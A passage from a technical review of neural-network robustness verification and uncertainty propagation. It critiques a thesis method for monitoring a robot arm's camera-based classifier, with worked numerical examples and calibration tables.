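2. If $l$ and $u$ are both positive or both negative, treat the neuron as a straight line, because it passes on either everything or nothing. Otherwise, enclose it between two straight lines.
3. Substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the limits on each output are straight-line functions of the pixels.
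4. Calculate the lowest and highest values of these functions within the radius, using a formula.
5. Check whether the lowest possible number for the original label exceeds the highest possible number for every other label. If so, try a larger $\delta$, and otherwise a smaller one.

If a neuron's input can range from −1 to 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the neuron outputs 0 but the line allows 0.75. Such gaps add up over many layers, so CROWN may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. But it never certifies a label that can change, unless there are rounding errors or software bugs.

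On a single processor core in 2018, CROWN took 1 to 2 seconds per image with a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, and 49 to 72 seconds per image with a six-layer network for colour photographs.

The certified radii were also small. For a seven-layer network on colour photographs, the average was 0.075 in Euclidean distance, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise of 2 grey levels moves such an image by 0.43, nearly six times the average radius. In the maximum norm, the average was 0.0017, less than half a grey level. An 8-bit camera can't record a change that small, so the proof would cover no stored image except the original. The true radii may have been much larger.

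### What verifiers achieve in 2026

CROWN's successors tighten the bounds by dividing the problem into cases. If a neuron's input can be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier treats the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 3 separately. The neuron's output is exactly a straight line in each range, so the gap disappears. But each division can double the number of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers, which would always reach an answer given enough time, still struggle with deep networks because their run time is exponential.

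*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 verifiers on the same problems. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that runs on GPUs, won. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. The table shows how many cases α,β-CROWN solved, either by proving the required property or by finding an image that violated it.

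| Task | Parameters in the network | Cases solved | Time limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 | about 210 seconds on average |
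| Large photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |

The difficulty of a case depends on more than the network's size. Some cases for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change, while the small transformers contain operations that are hard to enclose between straight lines. Another verifier, ACT, solved all 200 transformer cases. However, the organisers of that test had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so the test was poor at exposing false proofs.

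Verification of small networks has become much faster. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier verifier could take several hours to find the exact radius for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. The collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition have the same dimensions, and α,β-CROWN proved many of their required properties in 0.26 to 13 seconds each, excluding startup time. Even 0.26 seconds is as long as eight camera frames. Another verifier, NNV, proved a few properties of networks for databases and video streaming in 30 milliseconds or less, but those networks have at most 308 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph.

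*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reports finding robustness radii 1.3 times as fast by reusing work from one query to the next, but a proof that takes 10 seconds would have to run 300 times as fast to fit between two frames.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that labels 83.5 per cent of test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 grey levels per pixel alters the label. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 grey levels labelled only 57 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable against such changes for 35 per cent. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of verification attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

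A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier's code. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

### Estimating the steepest slope

Between a single derivative and a full proof there is a statistical compromise, a score called CLEVER. It estimates the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within the radius, also known as the local Lipschitz constant, from a sample of points:

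1. Draw several batches of random images within $\delta$ of the current one.
2. Calculate the slope $\|\nabla m\|$ at each image and keep the steepest from each batch.
3. Fit a distribution for extreme values to these maxima and estimate the limit that they approach.
4. Divide the margin by this limit to get an estimated safe radius.

For example, if the batch maxima were 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9, the fitted limit might be 5, and a margin of 2 would again give a radius of 0.4. Extreme-value statistics were developed for questions like this, such as how high a flood could rise, given the highest water level of each past year.

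Zhang and colleagues note that CLEVER works for large networks and reflects differences in robustness between them, but is not a certified bound. The sampled points can miss a narrow region with a very steep slope, and the estimated radius will then be too large. Overestimating the radius is the dangerous error for a safety function, whereas CROWN errs by underestimating it.

The score is also slow to compute. With 50 batches of 100 images, the computer has to calculate 5,000 slopes. If each slope takes as long as three ordinary runs of the network, at 0.22 milliseconds per run, one frame takes 3.3 seconds. CLEVER is therefore better suited to comparing networks before installation than to monitoring one while it is running.

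### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against worst-case changes by using random copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the usual version in 2019. The robot adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the most common label as its answer. From the share of copies with that label, it calculates a lower limit $p$ on the true probability of the label under this noise. If $p$ is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change shorter than

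$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share $p$ of the values lies.

If all 300 copies receive the same label, $p$ is 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.58. The counting method used the same 300 runs to limit how often random noise changes the label, whereas smoothing uses them to show, at the same confidence, that no change of up to 0.58, even the most damaging one, alters the smoothed network's label.

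But the guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so the robot has to act on the vote. The noise is also very strong, since 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 64 grey levels. A network not trained on such noisy images will often mislabel them, so the vote may be stable but wrong. Reducing the noise to the camera's own 2 grey levels shrinks the radius to 0.018. Using more copies increases the radius only slightly, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ grows very slowly as $p$ approaches 1.

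Unlike any current verifier, smoothing works for networks of any size and structure. It takes as long as counting label changes, about 67 milliseconds for 300 copies at the speed Levy and Katz achieved.

### Which disturbances to use

All these methods require choosing which changes to consider. The effect of that choice is easy to calculate if the margin is linear near the current image. Suppose again that the margin is 2 and changes by 5 per unit of distance in its steepest direction, on an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

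| Disturbance | Euclidean distance | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels | 0.22 | typically 0.04 |
| The worst possible change of the same size | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| A lamp that brightens every pixel by 5 grey levels | 0.55 | between 0 and 2.7, depending on the network |

In a 784-pixel image, random noise affects the network's output 28 times less than the worst change of the same size, because only a small part of the noise points in the direction in which the output changes fastest. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image. A lamp, however, changes all pixels together. If the network's sensitivities to bright and dark areas cancel, the lamp has no effect, but if they add up, it can change the label. A test in which the label stays the same on 300 noisy copies of the image would not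 reveal this.

Certified methods gain much less from assuming random noise. *PROVEN* (2018) calculates bounds that hold with a stated probability when the noise is random. At a probability of 99.99 per cent, the certified radius was up to 78.9 per cent larger than the worst-case radius for small networks and up to 32.8 per cent larger for large ones. One likely reason for the modest gain is that the lines used to bound each neuron's output still leave gaps when the noise is random.

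The worst-case change is usually too strict a test for accidental disturbances, and pixel noise is usually too lenient. A robot has to cope with motion blur, changes in light and objects that hide other objects. These alter many pixels at once, but an engineer can describe most of them with a few numbers, such as the length of the blur or the brightness of a lamp.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition joins a network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit to a network that reads them. The verifier then checks a small range of generator settings instead of a range of values for every pixel. Six tools solved all 72 cases. Their proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so how well they apply to real digits depends on how realistic those images are.

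The indoor-object problems in the table use a simpler method. Their designers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel while a simulated camera moved, and the verifier has to cover every combination of values within those ranges. Many of these combinations are images that no camera position would produce, so the movements have to be tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A camera on a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 17 mm between frames, well over a thousand times as far.

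Random sampling handles realistic disturbances more easily. An engineer can draw blur lengths, brightness levels and covering patches from the ranges that occur at the bench. Another option is to record frames under changing lamps, subtract a clean reference image from each, and add the differences to the current image. If the label stays the same in all 300 samples, the limit of about 1 per cent on the probability of a label change applies to those conditions.

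Some changes in the output are correct, however. A patch that hides the tip of a screwdriver may remove the only feature that distinguishes it from an awl, and the score should then fall. A pose network's output has to follow real movement. If a forearm moves by one pixel, or 17 mm on the bench, and this changes the image by a distance of 2.24, a correct network moves its estimate by 17 mm, or 7.6 mm per unit of image distance. If an engineer sets the sensitivity bound $k$ below that, the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the network tracks the arm properly.

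### What fits into 33 milliseconds

The robot can't use the full 33 milliseconds to measure robustness, because it also has to transfer the image, run the network for its normal output and plan its movement. If these take 10 milliseconds, the remaining 23 are enough to test about 100 copies of a small photograph at 0.22 milliseconds each. Networks that find people in full camera images are usually slower. At 2 milliseconds per copy, only 11 copies fit, and if the label doesn't change on any of them, the chance of a change could still be as high as 24 per cent.

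Ten copies are enough to reveal a very unstable label but too few to show that a label is stable. They are more useful when the output is a number. With 10 copies, the spread of the estimated wrist position is itself uncertain by about 24 per cent, the same as for 10 readings from any sensor with normally distributed errors. A controller can therefore tell that a frame with a spread of 60 mm, give or take 15, is worse than one with a spread of 5 mm. The same calculation works for a classifier's score margin, which can shrink noticeably before any label changes.

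Spreading the copies over several frames saves time but makes the result less specific to any one frame. At 30 frames per second, ten copies per frame take a second to add up to 300, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre in that time. Because the count covers the whole second, it may miss a single frame in which a hand disappeared behind a box.

Slow verifiers can still be useful before the robot starts work. Suppose an engineer proves overnight that the label of a stored reference image can't change within a radius of 0.4. A live frame that is 0.3 away from that image must then receive the same label, and the robot only has to subtract the two images to check the distance. The proof is of little use once something moves, because shifting an arm by one pixel changes the image by 2.24.

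## Combining the network's stability with sensor error bounds

The robot at the bench needs to know how sensor errors and the stability of the network's output together affect an estimate such as its distance to a tool or a wrist. Baek and colleagues combine the two using the probabilistic robustness inequality, and Baek's thesis gives the procedure step by step. Other researchers propagate the sensor noise through the network, or calculate the largest output error that a bounded sensor error can cause.

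### A physical meaning for each symbol

For a reference image $x_0$ and a live image $x'$ no further from it than $\delta$, the inequality becomes

$$\Pr\big(\|f(x')-f(x_0)\| \le k\,\|x'-x_0\|\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Baek interprets $\delta$ as covering the errors an engineer can estimate in advance, namely the camera's error and the delay between frames, which matters more the faster the robot moves. The sensitivity bound $k$ describes how strongly the network responds to the disturbance in the live image. The output distance is the deviation the engineer tolerates, for example because of a failure limit, and $\epsilon$ indicates how much confidence the result deserves.

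A single radius large enough to cover both noise and delay also includes images in which an object is partly hidden. On the grey image of 28 × 28 pixels used earlier, camera noise and a brighter lamp together change the image by 0.59, while an arm that moves by one pixel during the delay changes it by 2.24. A radius that covers all three has to be about 2.3. A sleeve that half hides a screwdriver, changing each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch by 0.4, changes the image by only 2.0, which is within that radius.

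Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that distances between pixel values capture only some of the changes that occur when a camera forms an image. They calculate the pixel values directly from the camera's position and orientation. For a camera mounted on the arm, an engineer could then state the tolerance for camera movement in millimetres and use $\delta$ only for noise and lighting.

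The tolerated deviation also grows with sensor noise, because the inequality allows an output change of $k$ times the measured input distance. Suppose $k = 0.9$ and a stain on the screwdriver changes the image by 0.1 and the scores by 0.2. The allowance is 0.09, so the frame fails. Adding camera noise of 0.22 that barely affects the scores raises the total distance to 0.24 and the allowance to 0.22, so a frame with the same stain passes. A separate, fixed limit on the output change would prevent this.

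If the outputs are softmax scores, their Euclidean distance cannot exceed $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, so no frame can fail once $k$ times the input distance is larger than that. With the values Baek chose for the final test, $k = 11.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, no frame could fail at any input distance above 0.12.

### Clean references and recorded ones

Baek distinguishes two cases. In the first, the reference is free of error. It may come from a simulation or be the original file of a picture that someone holds up to the camera. The input distance then measures only the disturbance in the live image. If the output changes too much within the chosen radius, the engineer can conclude that the camera, or whatever else produced the disturbance, needs replacing.

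A workshop rarely has such an image, since a simulated tray lacks the scratches and shadows of the real one. In the second case the reference is therefore a recording with an unknown error of its own. If $r$ is the reference's distance from the clean image and $d$ the measured distance between reference and live image, the live image's own distance $e$ from the clean image satisfies

$$|d-r| \le e \le d+r$$

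For $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, the live image may be between 0.2 and 0.8 from the clean one. A disturbance present in both images may not affect the distance between them. If the same lamp brightens both by 5 grey levels, each is 0.55 from the clean image, but the distance between them is zero.

| Quantity | With a clean reference | What a recorded reference leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input distance | The error in the live image | Which of the two images contains the error |
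| $\delta$ | The largest error tolerated in the live image | How much error a frame inside the radius contains |
| $k$ | The response to the error in the live image | The response to disturbances that both images share |
| Output distance | How far the disturbance has moved the answer | Whether either answer is close to the one for a clean image |
| $\epsilon$ | The permitted share of disturbed images that break the limit | How often the answer strays too far from the one for a clean image |

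Baek proposes approximating the clean image by subtracting the manufacturer's stated camera uncertainty from a static recording. But that uncertainty is a range, so subtracting it from a pixel can't recover the pixel's true value. Averaging 100 frames, as described earlier, cuts the random noise in the reference from a distance of 0.22 to 0.022, but it doesn't remove a constant error, such as a shadow present in every frame.

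The thesis also contains a test for whether the input uncertainty is the same in all directions. If two images at the same distance from the reference produce different output changes, Baek concludes that the uncertainty is asymmetric. That conclusion does not follow, because the network may respond more strongly in one direction, in which case even a camera with symmetric noise would produce both small and large output changes. Baek's practical advice is sounder. It is to test along the directions in which real images are likely to differ from the reference, because testing the whole radius takes too much computation.

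### Running the algorithm on three frames

The algorithm in the thesis takes as inputs the live images, the reference $x_0$, the network, the sensor uncertainties, a system function that combines them, a confidence level of $1-\epsilon$, a safety limit $\lambda$ and the number of time steps. It then works through the frames as follows:

1. Calculate the distance between the current frame and the reference.
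2. If the distance is at most $\delta$, check the inequality for this pair of images.
3. If the inequality holds, calculate the system uncertainty, print it and compare it with $\lambda$.
4. If the inequality fails, stop the system.
5. Go on to the next frame.

The second step depends on $\delta$ and $k$, which are missing from the list of inputs. The list includes a confidence level, but a single pair of images either satisfies the inequality or doesn't, so there is no probability to compare with that level. However, the procedure takes almost no time, because the robot has to run the network on the live image anyway and can store the output for the reference, leaving only two distances to calculate.

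Suppose the reference shows a screwdriver in the tray, with scores of 0.90 for screwdriver, 0.07 for bracket and 0.03 for bolt. The scores for screwdriver and bracket can't become equal unless the output moves by at least $(0.90-0.07)/\sqrt2 = 0.59$. With $\delta = 0.6$ and $k = 0.9$, the largest permitted change is 0.54, so every frame that passes keeps the label "screwdriver".

| Frame | Input distance | Scores for screwdriver, bracket, bolt | Output change | Permitted change | Action |
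|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and a slightly brighter lamp | 0.40 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.36 | Calculate the uncertainty |
| A reflection on the handle | 0.55 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Stop |
| A sleeve over half the screwdriver | 2.00 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.12 | Not checked | None |

For the frame with the brighter lamp, the algorithm has to calculate a system uncertainty. Baek assigns this to a function $\psi$ that would combine the robustness result and the measurement uncertainty into one figure, but the thesis never derives $\psi$. Baek argues that calibration on recorded data can take its place, because the engineer only needs to know which parameter values work. Without a formula, however, the robustness check only determines whether a frame passes. Frames whose outputs have moved by 0.01 and 0.35 both pass, and the sensor uncertainties alone then determine the system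 uncertainty.

Comparing the system uncertainty with $\lambda$ requires another conversion, because the safety limit in Baek and Kröger's work is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, while the system uncertainty may be in millimetres. The algorithm reports whether the limit holds but doesn't specify what to do if it doesn't.

The reflection on the handle stops the robot at once. Elsewhere in the thesis, Baek describes a robot that stops only when the rate of violations exceeds a critical value, and in the description of the experiment the robot slows down. Stopping based on the rate fits the meaning of $\epsilon$ better. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a window of 100 frames, the robot would stop after the sixth violation within the window. At 30 frames a second, the window lasts 3.3 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel 1.7 metres in that time.

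The sleeve case is the most dangerous of the three. The network classifies the screwdriver as a bracket with high confidence, but the frame lies outside the radius, so the algorithm skips the check and goes on to the next frame while the arm keeps moving. The algorithm probably skips the check because the original definition covers only pairs of images within $\delta$ of each other. The checking procedure of Mangal and colleagues therefore discards every sampled pair that is further apart. This is harmless when estimating a probability, but a robot still has to decide what to do with the frame.

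Baek mentions that the robot stopped after small unexpected changes, which suggests that the software in the experiment may have treated distant frames as failures. Writing that rule into the algorithm would be the obvious repair, but it would stop the robot during most ordinary work because a radius of 0.6 is narrow. If the arm is in the picture, a movement of about a quarter of a pixel, or 5 mm on the bench, uses the whole radius, and a hand reaching into the tray immediately exceeds it. Baek recommends the method mainly for repetitive tasks in which the surroundings hardly change.

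### One pair of images per frame

Passing the check is weak evidence about other images near the reference. *On the sensitivity of pose estimation neural networks* (2022) defines the Lipschitz constant of a network as the smallest number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs, the output distance is at most $L$ times the input distance. The ratio of output distance to input distance for a single pair is therefore only a lower bound on $L$. The frame with the brighter lamp has a ratio of $0.13/0.40 = 0.33$. An equally large change in another direction, such as a bright spot on the blade, might have a ratio of 2 and change the label.

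Baek restricts the method to networks whose output can be enclosed between two linear functions, as in CROWN, and argues that the proofs developed for deliberate attacks then carry over. But those proofs depend on bounds for each layer, which Baek's algorithm doesn't calculate, so it gives no proof for the frames that pass. The restriction is also unnecessary, because the algorithm only compares two outputs, which can be done with any network.

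To estimate a probability, the robot would need many pairs from the conditions at the bench. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues later worked on proving this kind of robustness. Their *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* assumes that one can build a statistical model of how the inputs are generated. For the tray, such a model would have to produce realistic sleeves, shadows and reflections. It is easier to add recorded disturbances to copies of the current frame and run the network on them, as described earlier, though this takes far longer than comparing two images.

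The frames of a whole shift also form a sample, and the share that violates the inequality is an estimate of a probability. However, all the pairs contain the same reference, and the estimate is an average over hours. The share may be 1 per cent for the whole shift but close to 100 per cent during the two seconds when the sleeve covers the tool.

A stable output can also be out of date. If a worker replaces the screwdriver with an awl that looks almost the same to the camera, the frame may stay within the radius and the scores may barely change. The check then passes because the network still outputs "screwdriver".

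### Passing sensor noise through the network

Another way to combine the two kinds of error is to describe each pixel by a mean and a variance and pass both through the network. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2020), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, take the noise from the sensor's specifications or from measurements and propagate it layer by layer. This needs no reference image, and the resulting uncertainty has the same unit as the output, for example millimetres for a wrist position.

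If a neuron adds up its inputs with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$, its mean and variance are

$$\mu = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j + b, \qquad v = \sum_j w_j^2\,v_j$$

The formula for $v$ comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement and applies to independent errors, with the weights as sensitivities. A ReLU needs a further step because it changes the shape of the distribution. For example, a normally distributed input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives a skewed output with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The method instead passes on a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as this output.

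The method treats all values within a layer as independent, which is its weak point. Suppose two neurons both copy the same pixel, which has noise of 2 grey levels, and a neuron in the next layer adds them. The true noise in the sum is 4 grey levels, but the method gives 2.8. If the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the true noise is zero, but the method still gives 2.8. Neighbouring neurons in an image network share many pixels, so both underestimates and overestimates occur.

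Changes in lighting make the problem worse. A neuron that averages 100 pixels reduces independent pixel noise from 5 grey levels to 0.5. If the uncertainty of 5 grey levels comes from a lamp's brightness instead, all the pixels shift together and the average is still uncertain by 5 grey levels. An engineer who treats the lamp's uncertainty as independent pixel noise would therefore underestimate its effect on this neuron tenfold.

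Loquercio and colleagues also account for gaps in the network's training. They run the network $T$ times, each time with a different random part of it switched off, a technique called dropout. Where the network has seen many similar examples, it has several ways to reach the answer and the runs agree. For unusual images they differ. The total variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{tot}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_t + (\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2\Big)$$

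where $\mu_t$ and $v_t$ are the mean and variance from run $t$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. If three runs place the wrist at 1.17, 1.20 and 1.23 metres, each with a standard deviation of 20 mm, the noise contributes 400 mm² and the disagreement between runs 600 mm². The total is 1,000 mm², or a standard deviation of 32 mm.

The two parts of the sum are connected because the sensor noise also affects the means $\mu_t$. A familiar object in a very noisy image can therefore have high model uncertainty, which methods that estimate the two parts separately would miss. The framework works with networks that are already trained. To choose how much of the network to switch off, it tries 20 rates and keeps the one that best fits the errors on labelled data. It was tested on steering, predicting how obstacles move, recognising objects and controlling a quadrotor, with reported accuracy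 up to 23 per cent better than that of earlier methods.

Calculating variances roughly doubles the work of each run. A network that normally takes 2 milliseconds would then take about 4, so five runs would fit into the 23 milliseconds left in the earlier time budget. Five runs are enough to detect strong disagreement, but they give only a rough estimate of its size.

### Bounding the worst error for a controller

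A variance describes typical errors, and a controller that must never cross a boundary needs a limit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, calculate one in two stages. They assume that the disturbance in the image is at most $\delta$ and enclose every output the network could then produce, using the same kind of straight-line limits as a verifier. This gives the worst estimation error, $\eta$. They then calculate every state that the controlled machine could reach if the estimate may be wrong by up to $\eta$ at each step:

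$$X_{n+1} = (A+BK)\,X_n \;\oplus\; (-BK)\,[-\eta,\eta] \;\oplus\; E\,W$$

$X_n$ is the set of possible states at step $n$. $A$ describes how the machine moves without control, $B$ describes the effect of a command, and $K$ describes the controller's response to the estimated state. $W$ contains the outside disturbances, which $E$ converts into changes of state. $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other, so the result includes the most harmful combination of errors.

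In a one-dimensional example, a robot holds its gripper at a set distance from a wrist and corrects 20 per cent of the estimated deviation at each step. If $R_n$ is the largest possible deviation at step $n$ and outside disturbances add at most 2 mm per step, then $R_{n+1} = 0.8R_n + 0.2\eta + 2$. With an error bound of $\eta = 50$ mm and a starting value of 50 mm, $R_n$ grows to 52 and then 53.6 mm, and levels off at 60 mm. With $\eta = 36$ mm it levels off at 46 mm. If the engineer has left 55 mm of room, the robot may work when $\eta$ is 36 mm but not when it is 50 mm.

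Wang and colleagues tested the two stages separately. For perception they used a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, with target outputs of 1 or 0. They let every pixel change by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. In the first of three versions of the network, the limits on the output error averaged −0.10 and +0.11 over 100 images, and the widest were −0.25 and +0.29. The outputs ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, so the largest limit was 23 per cent of that range. Wang and colleagues suspect that much of this width comes from the approximation and that the network's real errors are smaller.

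For control, they simulated an electric motor whose speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared four controllers, all stable in the ordinary sense, starting at 0.45, close to the boundary. With an estimation error of up to 0.05, they could prove that three of the controllers would stay within the limits for the next 15 steps (0.3 seconds), but they couldn't prove it for the fourth. When the error could be as large as 0.1, the proof also failed for one of those three.

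The motor controller therefore tolerated an error of 5 per cent of its permitted range but not 10 per cent, while the average error bound for the digit network was about 9 per cent of its output range. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the bounds on perception error would probably have to be tighter before a controller could use them. Wang and colleagues explain that they kept the case studies separate because they lacked suitable examples and the method was not efficient enough.

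Wang and colleagues also assume that the network is exactly right on a clean image, so $\eta$ contains only the effect of the disturbance. If the network misplaces a gloved wrist by 30 mm in perfect light, the engineer has to add those 30 mm to $\eta$. They consider this extension easy once the limit of the network's own error is known, but they consider that limit very hard to find.

### Adding 20 mm and 30 mm

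Suppose disturbances in the image shift the estimated wrist position by 20 mm, and the network's error on clean images is 30 mm. If the two errors are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{20^2+30^2} = 36$ mm. In the worst case, they point in the same direction and add up to 50 mm. With 40 mm of room, the robot may continue under the first calculation but has to stop under the second.

Which result is appropriate depends on what the two figures mean. The table shows how often the true combined error would exceed each result.

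| Meaning of 20 mm and 30 mm | Error above 36 mm | Error above 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of independent normal errors | 32% of frames | 17% of frames |
| 95 per cent limits of independent normal errors | 5% | 0.7% |
| 95 per cent limits of normal errors that always rise and fall together | 16% | 5% |
| Absolute limits of independent errors, with all values in between equally likely | 8% | Never |

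The sum of 50 mm is a true worst case only if both limits are absolute. Data sheets usually give limits with a confidence level, so the error can sometimes exceed the sum. If each limit fails on 5 per cent of frames and the relationship between the errors is unknown, at least one limit may fail on up to 10 per cent of frames. The 50 mm bound is then guaranteed to hold on only 90 per cent of frames.

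Independence is hard to justify at a workbench. When a lamp fails, the camera becomes noisier and the image looks less like the training data. If the 20 mm grows to 40 and the 30 mm to 60 in the same frames, the combined error is 72 mm, even if the directions of the two errors remain unrelated. The 36 mm calculated in good light would then be half of what the robot needs.

Adding errors directly becomes very cautious as the number of components grows. Nine independent errors of 10 mm have a root sum of squares of 30 mm but add up to 90 mm, and a robot that always allowed for 90 mm would make many false stops. A reasonable compromise is to add constant offsets and errors with a common cause directly, and to use the root sum of squares only for the rest. If a constant offset of up to 10 mm accompanies the errors of 20 and 30 mm, the total is $10 + 36 = 46$ mm.

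### Counting the camera's noise once

The combined figure can also be too large because the same error is counted twice. For example, an engineer might add camera noise to copies of an image and find that the wrist estimate scatters by 20 mm. The camera's specifications, converted to a position error at the same range, also give 20 mm. Both figures describe the effect of the same noise. Combining both with the network's 30 mm gives $\sqrt{20^2+20^2+30^2} = 41$ mm instead of 36 mm, enough to stop a robot with 40 mm of room. Straight addition would give 70 mm instead of 50 mm.

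Baek's method can lead an engineer to count the sensor noise twice, because the camera's error helps to set $\delta$ and the sensor uncertainties enter the system uncertainty again. This happens if the engineer converts the largest permitted output change, $k\delta$, into millimetres and then adds the camera's uncertainty. If the engineer uses the inequality only as a pass/fail check, the noise is counted once, but the final figure omits how strongly the network reacts to it. Loquercio and colleagues' variance already includes the sensor noise, so adding the camera's figure would count it twice.

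Test data can cause the same double counting. If the network's 30 mm was measured on ordinary camera images instead of clean ones, it already includes the 20 mm from the noise. The network alone then contributes $\sqrt{30^2-20^2} = 22$ mm, and the total is still 30 mm.

Some errors belong in the calculation twice because they affect the result in two ways. A tilted camera changes the image that the network receives and also makes the conversion from pixels to metres inaccurate. If the tilt shifts the estimated wrist position by 20 mm through the network and by 10 mm through the conversion, the total is 30 mm when both shifts have the same direction and 10 mm when they are opposed. Treating them as independent would give 22 mm, which is wrong in either case. By contrast, when a depth camera measures the distance after the network has found the wrist in a colour image, the depth error never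 passes through the network, so tests with disturbed colour images do not include it.

Random sampling avoids most of this bookkeeping if it samples the error sources themselves. For each trial, the computer draws a tilt, a noise pattern, a lamp setting and a delay, produces the corresponding image, runs the network and converts the result to metres. Each source is then counted once, and its effects along different paths add or cancel as they would on the real robot. An engineer can run thousands of trials before the robot goes into service and compare their spread with measurements of a target at a known position.

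## Setting the thresholds, and what the robot-arm test showed

Before the robot goes into service, an engineer has to choose two numbers: the tolerance radius $\delta$, within which the monitor checks a frame, and the sensitivity bound $k$, the largest permitted ratio of output change to input distance. There is no formula for either, so the engineer calibrates them by trying different values on recorded frames.

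### From recordings to a curve

A calibration at the bench could run as follows:

1. Write down the pixel scale, the distance measure and the type of output, which may be probabilities or raw scores.
2. Store a reference image, then record frames during normal work, under the usual lamps and at every speed the arm will use.
3. Calculate each frame's input distance, its output change and the ratio of output change to input distance.
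4. Choose a $\delta$, keep the frames within it, and plot the share whose ratio exceeds $k$ for a range of values of $k$. Repeat this for other values of $\delta$.
5. Record the disturbances that the monitor should catch, such as a sleeve over the tool, and plot a second curve for them.
6. Choose values that few normal frames but most disturbed frames violate, and test them on new recordings.

Suppose an engineer has 40 normal frames and 40 in which a sleeve makes the network mislabel the screwdriver.

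| $k$ | Normal frames that violate the condition | Mislabelled frames that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |

At $k = 2$ the monitor raises a false alarm on 2 normal frames and catches 34 of the 40 errors. At $k = 4$ it raises no false alarms but misses most of the errors. The false-alarm and detection curves can only fall as $k$ rises, because a larger $k$ permits a larger output change. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that the monitor works, and the engineer has to look at the gap between the two curves.

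The radius $\delta$ needs the same care, because if it is too small to include the frames with the sleeve, no value of $k$ will catch them.

### The test with digits and traffic signs

Baek tested the method on an industrial robot arm fitted with an Intel RealSense D435 camera, which recorded 30 frames a second. The arm moved from point to point while a neural network classified the images in view, which were handwritten digits from MNIST and traffic signs from GTSRB, both public datasets. Each calibration used 40 inputs, and Baek repeated the measurements at three arm speeds, which the thesis does not specify.

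The first round used clean images from the collections' own test data as references. The share of violations dropped steeply at small values of $k$ when $\delta$ was 0.1. Widening $\delta$ to 0.2 produced a plateau for the digits, where the share stopped falling over a range of $k$, but made little difference for the traffic signs.

In the second round, static recordings from the same camera replaced the clean images. The plateaus became much wider for both collections, and Baek identified 4.2 to 10.3 as the range where the camera's own error affects the result. The arm's speed mattered more for the digits than for the signs. Baek suggests that the traffic sign images probably already included such disturbances, because a system for traffic signs has to work from a moving vehicle.

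For the final test, Baek set $\delta = 0.2$ and $k = 11.8$, just above the plateau. Baek reasoned that the camera's constant error no longer has an effect there, so any remaining violations should come from something new.

### What the plateau measures

At each $k$, the curve shows the share of frames that violate the inequality because their ratio exceeds $k$, although the thesis calls this the rate of incorrect classifications. A plateau between 4.2 and 10.3 therefore means that few or no frames had a ratio in that range. If each of the 40 inputs supplied one frame, a single frame would shift the curve by 2.5 percentage points, and such a gap could easily arise by chance.

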